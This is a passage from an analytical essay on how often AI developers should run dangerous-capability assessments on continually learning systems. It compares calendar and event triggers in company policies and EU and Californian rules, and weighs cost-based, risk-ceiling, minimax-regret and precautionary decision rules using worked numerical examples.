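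A milder, more useful version would keep the backstop but set a minimum time between assessments, so that a faulty probe could not trigger a new one every few days. Control engineers use such limits. *Sporadic event-based control of first-order linear stochastic systems* starts from the premise that any real event-based controller needs a minimum time between events, and finds that schemes with such a limit can still outperform periodic ones. For a learning system, a signal much stronger than the one that prompted the last assessment should override the limit.

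### What control engineering adds

Control engineers have compared calendar and event rules mathematically. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, consider a quantity that wanders at random and a controller meant to keep it near zero. A periodic controller measures and corrects the quantity at fixed intervals. An event-based controller acts only when the quantity has moved a distance *d* from zero, and immediately resets it to zero.

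For a fair comparison, both controllers should act equally often. The variance of the random movement grows by one unit per unit of time, so the quantity takes *d*² units of time on average to reach the limit, and the periodic controller must act at that interval. Its errors then have a variance of about 0.79*d*², against *d*²/6 for the event-based controller. To do equally well, the periodic controller would have to act 3 + √3, or about 4.7, times as often.

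Some of that advantage comes from the sudden correction to zero, which the ordinary periodic controller can't make. When Åström and Bernhardsson let the periodic controller make it too, the variance grew steadily from zero to *d*² between corrections, averaging *d*²/2, and the ratio fell to three. Most of the improvement therefore comes from choosing when to act. They also found that event-based control has a larger advantage when the quantity tends to run away from zero and corrections are far apart. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) extends the comparison to a class of more complicated systems, and the event-based controller again does better at the same average rate of correction.

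The worked example shows a similar gain. For the same number of full assessments, the working probe reduces the average delay from 2.3 months to 0.6, a factor of nearly four. The two problems otherwise differ in important ways, because the event-based controller measures the quantity continuously and without error, whereas a developer gets a noisy probe score once a month and has to pay for it.

Åström and Bernhardsson also consider a controller that checks the quantity at short intervals instead of continuously. The extra variance is negligible if the checks are much more frequent than the corrections. But with monthly checks and a *d*² of 4.5 months, the variance nearly doubles according to their formula, and about half the advantage is lost. Even a probe with good error rates may be too slow if it runs monthly on a system that changes every five hours.

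The control-theory model also doesn't account for a probe that fails to detect a change. If the sensor failed, an event-based controller would never act, while a periodic one with a second sensor would still correct the error on its next scheduled date. Control theory therefore supports adding event triggers to a schedule, but it gives no reason to drop the scheduled assessments.

### The first company rules

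The leading developers' first safety policies combined calendar and event triggers, and measured events by growth in effective compute. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

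Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used two triggers: a fourfold increase, and three months of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. In October 2024 the company lengthened the three months to six because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

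Anthropic had just reviewed its first year under the policy. It reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and that staff had used the extra time to improve elicitation. Some evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought these gaps had probably not hidden much ability, but it extended the interval, partly to avoid rushed work.

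In the worked example, if six-monthly assessments have a hit rate of 0.8 and false reports are ignored, three-monthly assessments are the better policy unless their hit rate is below about 0.69, roughly eleven percentage points lower. Missing basic elicitation techniques could plausibly lower the hit rate that much, but Anthropic published no estimate of the effect.

The faster progress is, the more often the compute ratios would have required a test. Anthropic's current policy illustrates a doubled rate of progress with effective compute that grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. The table applies both growth rates to the early ratios.

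| Developer | Increase that required new evaluations | Time to reach it at ninefold growth a year | Time to reach it at 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Twofold | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Anthropic | Fourfold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

If effective compute grew ninefold a year, Anthropic's six-month limit would have triggered a new assessment before the fourfold increase in compute did. The compute trigger would have come first only if effective compute grew more than sixteenfold a year.

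A compute ratio is useful because it makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up, without anyone having to change the rule. But it may shorten the interval too much. If progress and the crossing rate both double, a compute ratio halves the time between tests, whereas the square-root rule for the best fixed interval shortens it by only 29%. Effective compute also leaves out gains from stored memory, so only the time limits on fine-tuning and similar improvements could have covered those gains.

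None of the three companies published a calculation of test prices and expected harm to support its ratio. The largest ratio was three times the smallest, although the companies were building similar systems and worrying about similar disasters.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced the old rule with periodic Risk Reports. Under Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report covers every model publicly deployed as of a "coverage date", which may be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports.

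Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between Risk Reports when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also do so when an internal model is found to be one that could pose significantly greater risks of the kinds just mentioned, and it then has 30 days to publish. Each of these analyses covers a single model and doesn't replace the next Risk Report, so the calendar stays the same.

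This scheme sets a deadline for the Risk Report, not for the tests behind it. The report has to include capability and alignment evaluations for each model it covers, and the policy commits the company to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk. But the policy sets no maximum age for test results, so Anthropic could meet the deadline with an argument based on old ones, as long as it stood by the conclusion. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

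The calendar trigger covers learning after release reasonably well, because each report must describe the deployed models as they are on the coverage date. If a model had gained a hazardous skill from its users since the last report, the next one would cover it. But the delay could be long. If the system crossed a threshold the day after a coverage date and nobody noticed, the first report to cover the change might appear seven months later, because the earlier report would be published 30 days after its coverage date and the next one six months after that.

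The event triggers are a weaker protection. Both concern "a model", and the one for public models applies at deployment. Anthropic decides whether a new version of a continually retrained model counts as a deployment, and a growing store of memory probably doesn't count. For internal models, Anthropic must publish what it knows within 30 days of determining that the risk has increased, but this deadline doesn't limit how long it can take to detect the increase.

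Version 3.4 introduced the coverage date so that staff could write thorough reports without adding very recent changes at short notice. That is a sensible reason for a gap between the evidence and the report, and it fits the 2024 lesson about rushed work, but it doesn't show that three to six months is the right interval. The worked example's best interval, 4.5 months, falls within that range, but the example's inputs are invented.

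### A threshold met between reports

Events in late 2026 tested how quickly this scheme can recognise when a threshold has been crossed, in this case the one for AI that automates AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, a company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation.

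Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models as of 15 July and, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to the unredacted version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

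Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold by itself, but called the assessment uncertain.

If the July models did cross the threshold, the public announcement came 118 days later. That is well within the delay the schedule allows, and there may have been no delay at all, since the crossing could have come later. The case is better evidence about the kind of signal a trigger uses. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing of 2 November that much of the evidence on the pace of progress consists of lagging indicators, and that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after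 it had occurred. A benchmark, for example, shows faster progress only after the research that caused it.

A trigger based on expectations can fire earlier, which gives it some of the effect of a safety buffer, but it is harder for outsiders to check. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing. Zinner points out that the filing didn't say which models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A developer could also delay a trigger by making modest forecasts. To prevent that, it could record its forecasts in advance and let an outside evaluator compare them with the results.

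The announcement also came through an unusual channel. Zinner found no separate statement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was still the August report. Securities law, which requires companies to tell investors about material risks, may have led Anthropic to disclose the change sooner than its reporting schedule would have.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind since the first rules

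Both companies have since moved away from fixed compute ratios. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold not already covered by its safeguards. Examples include new frontier models, significant changes to how people can use an existing model, and incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in ability. The framework sets no maximum time between assessments.

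OpenAI's framework calls for testing in two stages, much like a probe and a full assessment. Automated "scalable evaluations" have preset score levels that indicate the system may have crossed a capability threshold. "Deep dives", which can include work by outside experts and laboratory studies, provide further evidence on whether it has. For a learning system, the framework's weak point is the clause on updates with unexpectedly large gains, because someone has to measure a gain before it can count as unexpected. A company that relied on staff to suspect a large gain might miss one that automated tests on every release would detect.

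Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026 relies on the alert thresholds described earlier, so it also requires tests. The third edition, from September 2025, called for another risk assessment if a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. That would cover retraining after release, though the framework again gives no number for "material". The company has replaced a precise rule, which was probably wrong for some systems, with a flexible one that is hard for outsiders to check.

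Neither company explains its current timing by comparing the cost of testing with the harm from delay. Leaving a number out of the framework avoids setting the wrong one, but staff still have to choose a date, possibly under commercial pressure.

### European and Californian rules

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the full combination. Under Measure 1.2, companies that have signed it run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or similar conditions. These evaluations can be automated, so they correspond to probes. If the results or other evidence warrant it, the company has to assess the model more deeply or repeat the full process of assessing and reducing risks. The full process is also compulsory before a model goes on the market and whenever certain conditions in Measure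 7.6 apply.

Measure 7.6 requires each signatory to update the Model Report it sends to the EU's AI Office when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools, a serious incident or a flaw in the earlier evaluations can provide such grounds. When a signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish the report update and the full process before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months.

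One exception to the six-month rule applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and permitted uses have not changed since the last report. This suits a fixed model, since new tests would probably repeat the old results. The developer of a system that keeps learning could rarely claim the exception honestly, because it would need a recent test to know that nothing had changed.

Measure 1.3 sets a longer interval for reviewing the safety framework itself. A signatory must review whether the framework is still adequate, and whether the company is following it, every twelve months or sooner if there are grounds for doubt. This review covers procedures and doesn't test the model again, but it gives the company a regular occasion to check whether its cutoffs and intervals still make sense.

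Of these schemes, the Code covers learning after release most clearly, and it links the event and calendar triggers to a renewed assessment as well as to a report. But it lets the company decide what counts as a material change, and it doesn't derive its six- or twelve-month intervals from costs. Round numbers are easy to remember and enforce, which may justify them in a rule that has to fit many companies. Six months is also close to the best interval in the worked example, but it would cost about three times the minimum if delay caused $180 million of harm a month, the top of the earlier range for biological misuse.

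California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) uses both event and calendar triggers for reporting. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. This schedule doesn't by itself oblige them to run new tests. The event trigger could cover a retrained model if the change was substantial, but it is poorly suited to a system that changes by accumulating memory.

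Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stricter event triggers on 30 November 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, under the plan, companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block training or deployment if they judged the risk unacceptable. These triggers would catch some dangers much earlier than a rule tied to public release. But a law covering "new" models would still need to specify when a model that never stops training becomes a new one.

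### Small changes that add up

That question arises under all of these schemes. Suppose a company releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, and each version is 1% more able than the last. This growth rate is invented and much faster than is typical. No single release would look like a significant change, but after two weeks and 67 releases, the system's ability would have nearly doubled.

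A trigger that compares each version with the one before it would never fire if each gain were smaller than the cutoff. The developer should instead compare the current version with the last one that had a full assessment, so that small gains add up until they reach the cutoff. Anthropic's off-cycle rule does this by comparing a new model with those whose risks the company has already analysed. The same comparison would work for stored memory if the developer ran the probe on the system with its current memory and kept a copy of its memory from the last full assessment.

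| Scheme | Calendar trigger | Event trigger | What falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Six months of accumulated improvements after training | Fourfold effective compute | Full assessment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months | Significantly more capable or riskier model | Report or analysis, with no limit on the age of the tests |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | New or changed deployment that might reach a threshold | Automated tests, then deeper ones |
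| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No fixed number of months | Alert threshold reached | Closer assessment and a response plan |
| EU Code | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Material change, incident or flawed evidence | Full risk process and an updated report |
| California | Three months, or another reasonable schedule | New or substantially modified model | Reports and summaries |

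A developer could meet the EU Code and still choose much tighter triggers. For a system like the one in the worked example, the developer could run the probe on every version it kept for more than a few days, measure gains relative to the last fully assessed version, and keep a separate six-month clock for each threshold. The written rule would also need to name the person who can order the assessment and the budget that pays for it, because otherwise an assessment triggered in the last week of a quarter is easy to put off.

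## Setting triggers when the harm cannot be priced

The square-root rule and the cutoffs for warning signals need figures for delay harm and the crossing rate. A critic can object that, for catastrophic misuse, nobody knows either figure to within a factor of ten. Published risk models give ranges spanning a factor of a hundred or more, and nobody has measured how often learning systems cross dangerous-capability thresholds. Bova and colleagues built their model around levels of capability rather than harm, partly because data on the harm are lacking.

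The best interval between assessments depends on the product of the crossing rate and the delay harm. If each could be ten times higher or lower than in the worked example, the product could be a hundred times higher or lower. The best interval could then be anything from two weeks to nearly four years.

### When rare disasters dominate the average

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why better research may not settle the numbers soon. Past incidents provide little data, and it is hard to estimate the risk of events that are very unlikely and very harmful. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on possible attackers.

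Delay harm is an average, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that while a crossing is undiscovered, a disaster ten times as large is still one-fifth as likely. The table uses invented probabilities that follow this pattern, and each row adds one more size of disaster to the total.

| Largest disaster counted | Its chance per month | Total delay harm per month | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
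| $100 million | 2% | $2 million | 10 months |
| $1 billion | 0.4% | $6 million | 5.8 months |
| $10 billion | 0.08% | $14 million | 3.8 months |
| $100 billion | 0.016% | $30 million | 2.6 months |
| $1 trillion | 0.0032% | $62 million | 1.8 months |

More than half of the final total comes from a disaster that would happen about once in every 2,600 years that a system spends past the threshold undetected. No record of past events could confirm or refute that rate, yet leaving the disaster out would lengthen the best interval between assessments by nearly half. If the pattern extended to even larger disasters, the average would keep rising.

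### The price implied by any interval

The usual reply is that the developer has to choose some interval, and any choice implies a price. The square-root rule can run backwards. If *C* is the price of an assessment, *r* the crossing rate and *T* the chosen interval, then *T* is the best choice only if:

delay harm = 2*C*/(*rT*²)

| Interval | Implied delay harm per month if the crossing rate is 0.5% | If it is 0.05% |
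|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $200 million | $2 billion |
| 2 months | $50 million | $500 million |
| 3 months | $22 million | $222 million |
| 6 months | $5.6 million | $56 million |
| 12 months | $1.4 million | $14 million |

A company that refuses to price a catastrophe but tests every six months is therefore acting as if delay harm were about $5.6 million a month. If its managers think $50 million is more realistic, they can justify six months only by believing that a crossing happens about once in 150 years. If they expect crossings more often than that, the interval is too long by their own standards. The same check works across thresholds. If the tests cost the same and the crossing rates are equal, a company that tests biological abilities every three months and cyber abilities every six is treating the biological harm as four times as large.

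The critic can fairly answer that the managers never held any such belief and chose six months because it suited the staff. The implied price still shows whether their choice is consistent with what they say about the danger, even though it doesn't show what the harm really is. The managers also don't need to know the harm precisely, because testing every six months costs at most 25% more than the best schedule for any delay harm between $1.4 million and $22 million a month. But the objection still applies where the plausible range is wider, as it is for biological misuse.

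### A ceiling on the chance of an undiscovered crossing

Some safety regulators avoid pricing each decision by limiting how likely an accident may be. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a *risk threshold* and define it by the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for instance, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Supporters of these limits want companies to decide how much risk is acceptable before they see an estimate of it, because afterwards companies have a strong incentive to call any result acceptable.

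For a learning system, the developer could set a ceiling on the chance that the system has crossed a capability threshold without anyone noticing. If assessments are perfect, that chance is zero just after each one and rises to about *r* × *T* just before the next, so the longest permitted interval is the ceiling divided by the crossing rate, *r*. In the worked example, a 1% ceiling requires an assessment every two months. That schedule would be the cheapest only if delay harm were $50 million a month. At the example's $10 million, it costs about a third more than the cheapest schedule. The six-month schedule corresponds to a 3% ceiling.

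The ceiling removes the need to estimate harm, but it makes the testing interval more sensitive to the crossing rate. If the true rate is ten times the estimate, the interval must be ten times shorter, whereas the square-root rule would shorten it by a factor of about three. The assessment's hit rate of 0.8 reduces the permitted interval from two months to 1.6 if misses are independent. If the assessment always misses the same fifth of crossings, the chance of an undetected crossing passes 1% after ten months, however often the company tests. In that case, only a different kind of test can keep the system under the ceiling.

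Somebody also has to choose the 1%, and a chance of crossing is not a chance of harm. A developer could instead borrow a limit on deaths from another industry. Suppose that the example's delay harm consists entirely of the chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. At $8.75 million per life, that chance would be about 0.11% for each month of undiscovered crossing. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits on accidents of this size:

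| Limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths | Highest yearly chance | Interval needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances, "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 | 2.9 months |
| UK, transport of dangerous substances, "acceptable" below | 1 in 1 million | 21 hours |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels, "unacceptable" above | 1 in 1 billion | 77 seconds |

Repeated testing can't meet the stricter limits, so the developer would need stronger safeguards from the start. The calculation also needs the monthly chance of a disaster, one of the figures the critic says nobody knows. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that such limits work in aviation because regulators have records of past failures and understand how aircraft fail, but they have neither for AI.

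Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company would use risk thresholds to help set its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. If a risk estimate exceeded a risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or run an extra set of thorough tests, which would make the risk threshold a kind of trigger.

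Regulators may also rely on prices when they choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators seem to copy limits from other industries or countries, but the shipping industry derived its own from an estimate of costs and benefits. Many industries use two limits. Above the higher one, the risk is unacceptable regardless of cost. Between the two, the company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. For testing, this might mean a firm limit of six months between assessments and a duty to test more often whenever the company can afford to.

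A developer can get around a ceiling most easily by underestimating the crossing rate, since halving the estimate doubles the permitted interval. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to encourage such underestimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each estimate one step on the way to harm, so that no single person can control the result.

The company can also cheat by splitting one broad threshold into several narrow ones. If it uses four and allows a 1% chance of an undiscovered crossing for each, the overall chance can approach 4%. When the US space industry combined three separate limits on launch risks, it set the new limit at roughly the sum of the old ones. A developer could do the reverse, fixing the total first and then dividing it among the thresholds.

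### Minimax regret

Another approach uses a range of possible harms without estimating how likely each one is. The *regret* of a choice is its loss minus the loss from the best choice available, given what the harm turns out to be. The *minimax regret* rule selects the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) traces the rule to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. Planners use it for flood defences and energy systems, where they can describe possible futures but have no reasonable way to assign probabilities to them.

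Suppose the company can test every three or six months, and the harm from delay is either $0.5 million or $25 million a month. The table shows total monthly costs in thousands of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| Interval | Harm is $0.5 million | Harm is $25 million | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 170 (80) | 354 (0) | 80 |
| 6 months | 91 (0) | 458 (104) | 104 |

Testing every three months has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule selects it. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) interprets maximum regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay. Here, the company's choice could, in hindsight, have wasted at most $80,000 a month. A company that minimised expected cost would instead test every six months if it thought the higher harm was less than 43% likely.

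Supporters of the rule prefer it to minimising the worst possible cost. Anderson and Zachary point out that if one scenario is a disaster under every option, a planner who looks only at the worst cost will base the decision entirely on that scenario, even if the options barely differ in it. Minimising regret gives weight to the scenarios where the choice makes a real difference.

The rule still needs the price of a test, the crossing rate and both ends of the range of harm. If the higher harm were $20 million instead of $25 million, the rule would select six months. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities in this way often rely instead on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

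Someone could also exploit the rule. Suppose a manager who prefers six months adds a two-year interval to the list. That interval becomes the cheapest option when harm is low, at $51,000 a month. The largest regret for the three-month interval rises to $120,000, while for the six-month interval it stays at $104,000, so the rule now selects six months. Adding the two-year interval changes the result even though nobody would choose it, since its own largest regret is more than $1 million. Anderson and Zachary see the same danger when a planner uses the rule to choose between projects from competing firms.

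The company can close this loophole by considering every possible interval from the start. The rule then has a simple solution. If the best intervals for the lowest and highest harm are *T*₁ and *T*₂, the interval with the smallest maximum regret is their harmonic mean:

*T* = 2/(1/*T*₁ + 1/*T*₂)

In this case *T*₁ is 20 months and *T*₂ is 2.8, so the company should test about every five months. The formula also covers every harm within the range, because the regret is always largest at one end. For the earlier biological misuse range, $0.7 million to $180 million a month, it gives two months. Whoever sets the worst case largely sets the interval, because doubling the top of that range shortens the interval to 1.4 months, while doubling the bottom hardly changes it.

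When there are only two options, choosing between them at random can reduce the largest expected regret. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when neither option is better in every case, the minimax-regret choice is always partly random. In the table, the company would choose testing every three months with a probability of 57% and every six months otherwise, lowering the largest expected regret from $80,000 to $45,000. A company with many similar systems could test 57% of them every three months and the rest every six.

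Minimax regret can also help when the developer knows only a range for the chance of a crossing. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) considers a doctor who must choose between aggressive treatment and watching a patient who may be ill. When treatment removes the disease, the doctor should treat under this rule if the midpoint of the range for the chance of illness is above the chance at which both options are equally good. In the worked example, safeguards and doing nothing are equally good at a 10% chance of a crossing. If the company knows only that the chance is between 1% and 25%, the midpoint is 13%, so it should add safeguards.

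Dominitz and Manski also let decision makers give less weight to scenarios they find hard to take seriously. The weights range from zero to one and, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to one. If the company gave the $25 million case a weight of 0.5 and the other case full weight, the rule would select six months from the original table. A developer therefore doesn't have to either count an extreme scenario fully or ignore it, but it could choose the weight to get the interval it wanted.

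### Precaution

The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that continued use is safe. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* recognises this principle in its opening recitals, particularly for risks where scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment". Its measures similarly allow a company to proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The company's report to the EU's AI Office must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for finding them acceptable would no longer hold.

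A precautionary trigger rule sets an expiry date on the evidence of safety. When the backstop interval ends or one of the listed conditions occurs, the developer must strengthen safeguards or restrict the system until a new assessment supports returning to the previous arrangement. Under the cost-based rules, a system whose assessment is late usually stays in use unchanged. This difference would have mattered in 2026, when Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations. The expiry date gives the developer a reason to test, as a fine for skipping a scheduled assessment would, and a regulator can enforce the date without estimating the harm.

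A precautionary rule still has to specify how sure the developer must be that the system is below the threshold. If the standard is 99%, the rule is the same as the 1% ceiling, and the evidence in the example expires after two months. At 97% it lasts about six months, and at 99.9% only six days. Requiring certainty would rule out every system, because no assessment has a perfect hit rate.

Dominitz and Manski show that precaution also involves an assumption about how bad surprises can be. They draw on the economists Grant and Quiggin, who argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks underestimates the cost of an option whose results depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". Suppose the company's six-monthly assessment is late and the chance of a crossing is 3%. On the known figures, leaving the system alone has an expected loss of $1.5 million and safeguards cost $5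 million, so leaving it alone is $3.5 million better. If the company gives unforeseen events a weight of 1%, safeguards become the better choice when such an event would cost at least $350 million more without them. A supporter of precaution may find that figure easy to believe, but relying on it still means making an assumption about the size of the harm.

Restrictions can also cause unexpected harm. A filter on biological questions might block vaccine research, and limits on a cyber system might leave defenders without help during an attack. The Code therefore balances precaution with a principle of proportionality, under which scrutiny should match the risk and companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

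The easiest way to game a precautionary approach is to write a weak justification. A company that drafts its own list of conditions could choose ones that will almost never occur, such as a confirmed mass-casualty attack. The Code also allows risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which are harder to prove wrong than numbers. But it requires companies to estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk level any of their models has reached. An official could compare those forecasts with later results and demand stronger evidence from a company that was repeatedly too optimistic.

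The rule could also miss systems that need it, such as a small specialised model that has learned a hazardous skill from its users. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

### What clean results show about the crossing rate

All three approaches still depend on an estimate of how likely a crossing is, which a developer can improve as assessments accumulate. Suppose the developer initially considers crossing rates of 0.05%, 0.5% and 5% a month equally likely. It then runs four six-monthly assessments, which we assume are perfect, and all find the system below the threshold. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each rate is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance of those four results at that rate.

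| Crossing rate per month | Probability before | Chance of two years without a crossing | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 33% | 98.8% | 46% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 88.7% | 41% |
| 5% | 33% | 29.2% | 13% |

The average crossing rate falls from 1.85% to 0.9% a month, and the best interval lengthens from 2.3 to 3.3 months. Clean results make the highest rate less likely but barely help the company tell the two lower rates apart. If 0.05% and 0.5% started out equally likely, it would take more than 40 years without a crossing to make 0.05% ten times as likely.

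A developer using minimax regret would treat the results differently. In the version Dominitz and Manski describe, the developer would commit to a complete rule before seeing any data, and the data would not change the weights on the scenarios. This suits a trigger, which the developer fixes in advance anyway. The rule could still lengthen the interval between assessments after four clean ones, as long as the developer had compared that rule with the alternatives beforehand.

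Updating on clean results can lead a developer to test less often just because its tests are weak. An assessment that never found anything would give the same four clean results at any crossing rate, and a developer that believed the assessment was perfect would lengthen its interval to 3.3 months. If the assessment always missed one kind of crossing in five, the average rate would fall only to about 1.1%. The developer should therefore check the assessment's hit rate, for instance on systems known to have hidden abilities, before it uses a clean record to justify fewer tests.

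The record is even less informative if ability can jump. The calculation assumes that the next two years will resemble the last two, but a new training method or memory system can suddenly change the crossing rate. Suppose the rate is only 0.05% in ordinary months, but each major change to the system has a 5% chance of taking it past the threshold. Two clean years without a major change provide no evidence about that 5%. Because 5% is well above the 2.1% at which an assessment is worth running, the company should run one as soon as it makes such a change, whatever its record.

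For jumps, the number of major changes to the system matters more than the number of months. Suppose the company thinks the chance of a crossing at each change is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%. After three changes without a crossing, its average estimate is still 2.6%, enough to justify an assessment after the fourth. It would need more than a dozen changes without a crossing before this evidence justified skipping an assessment, and the evidence would barely apply to a kind of change it had never tried before.
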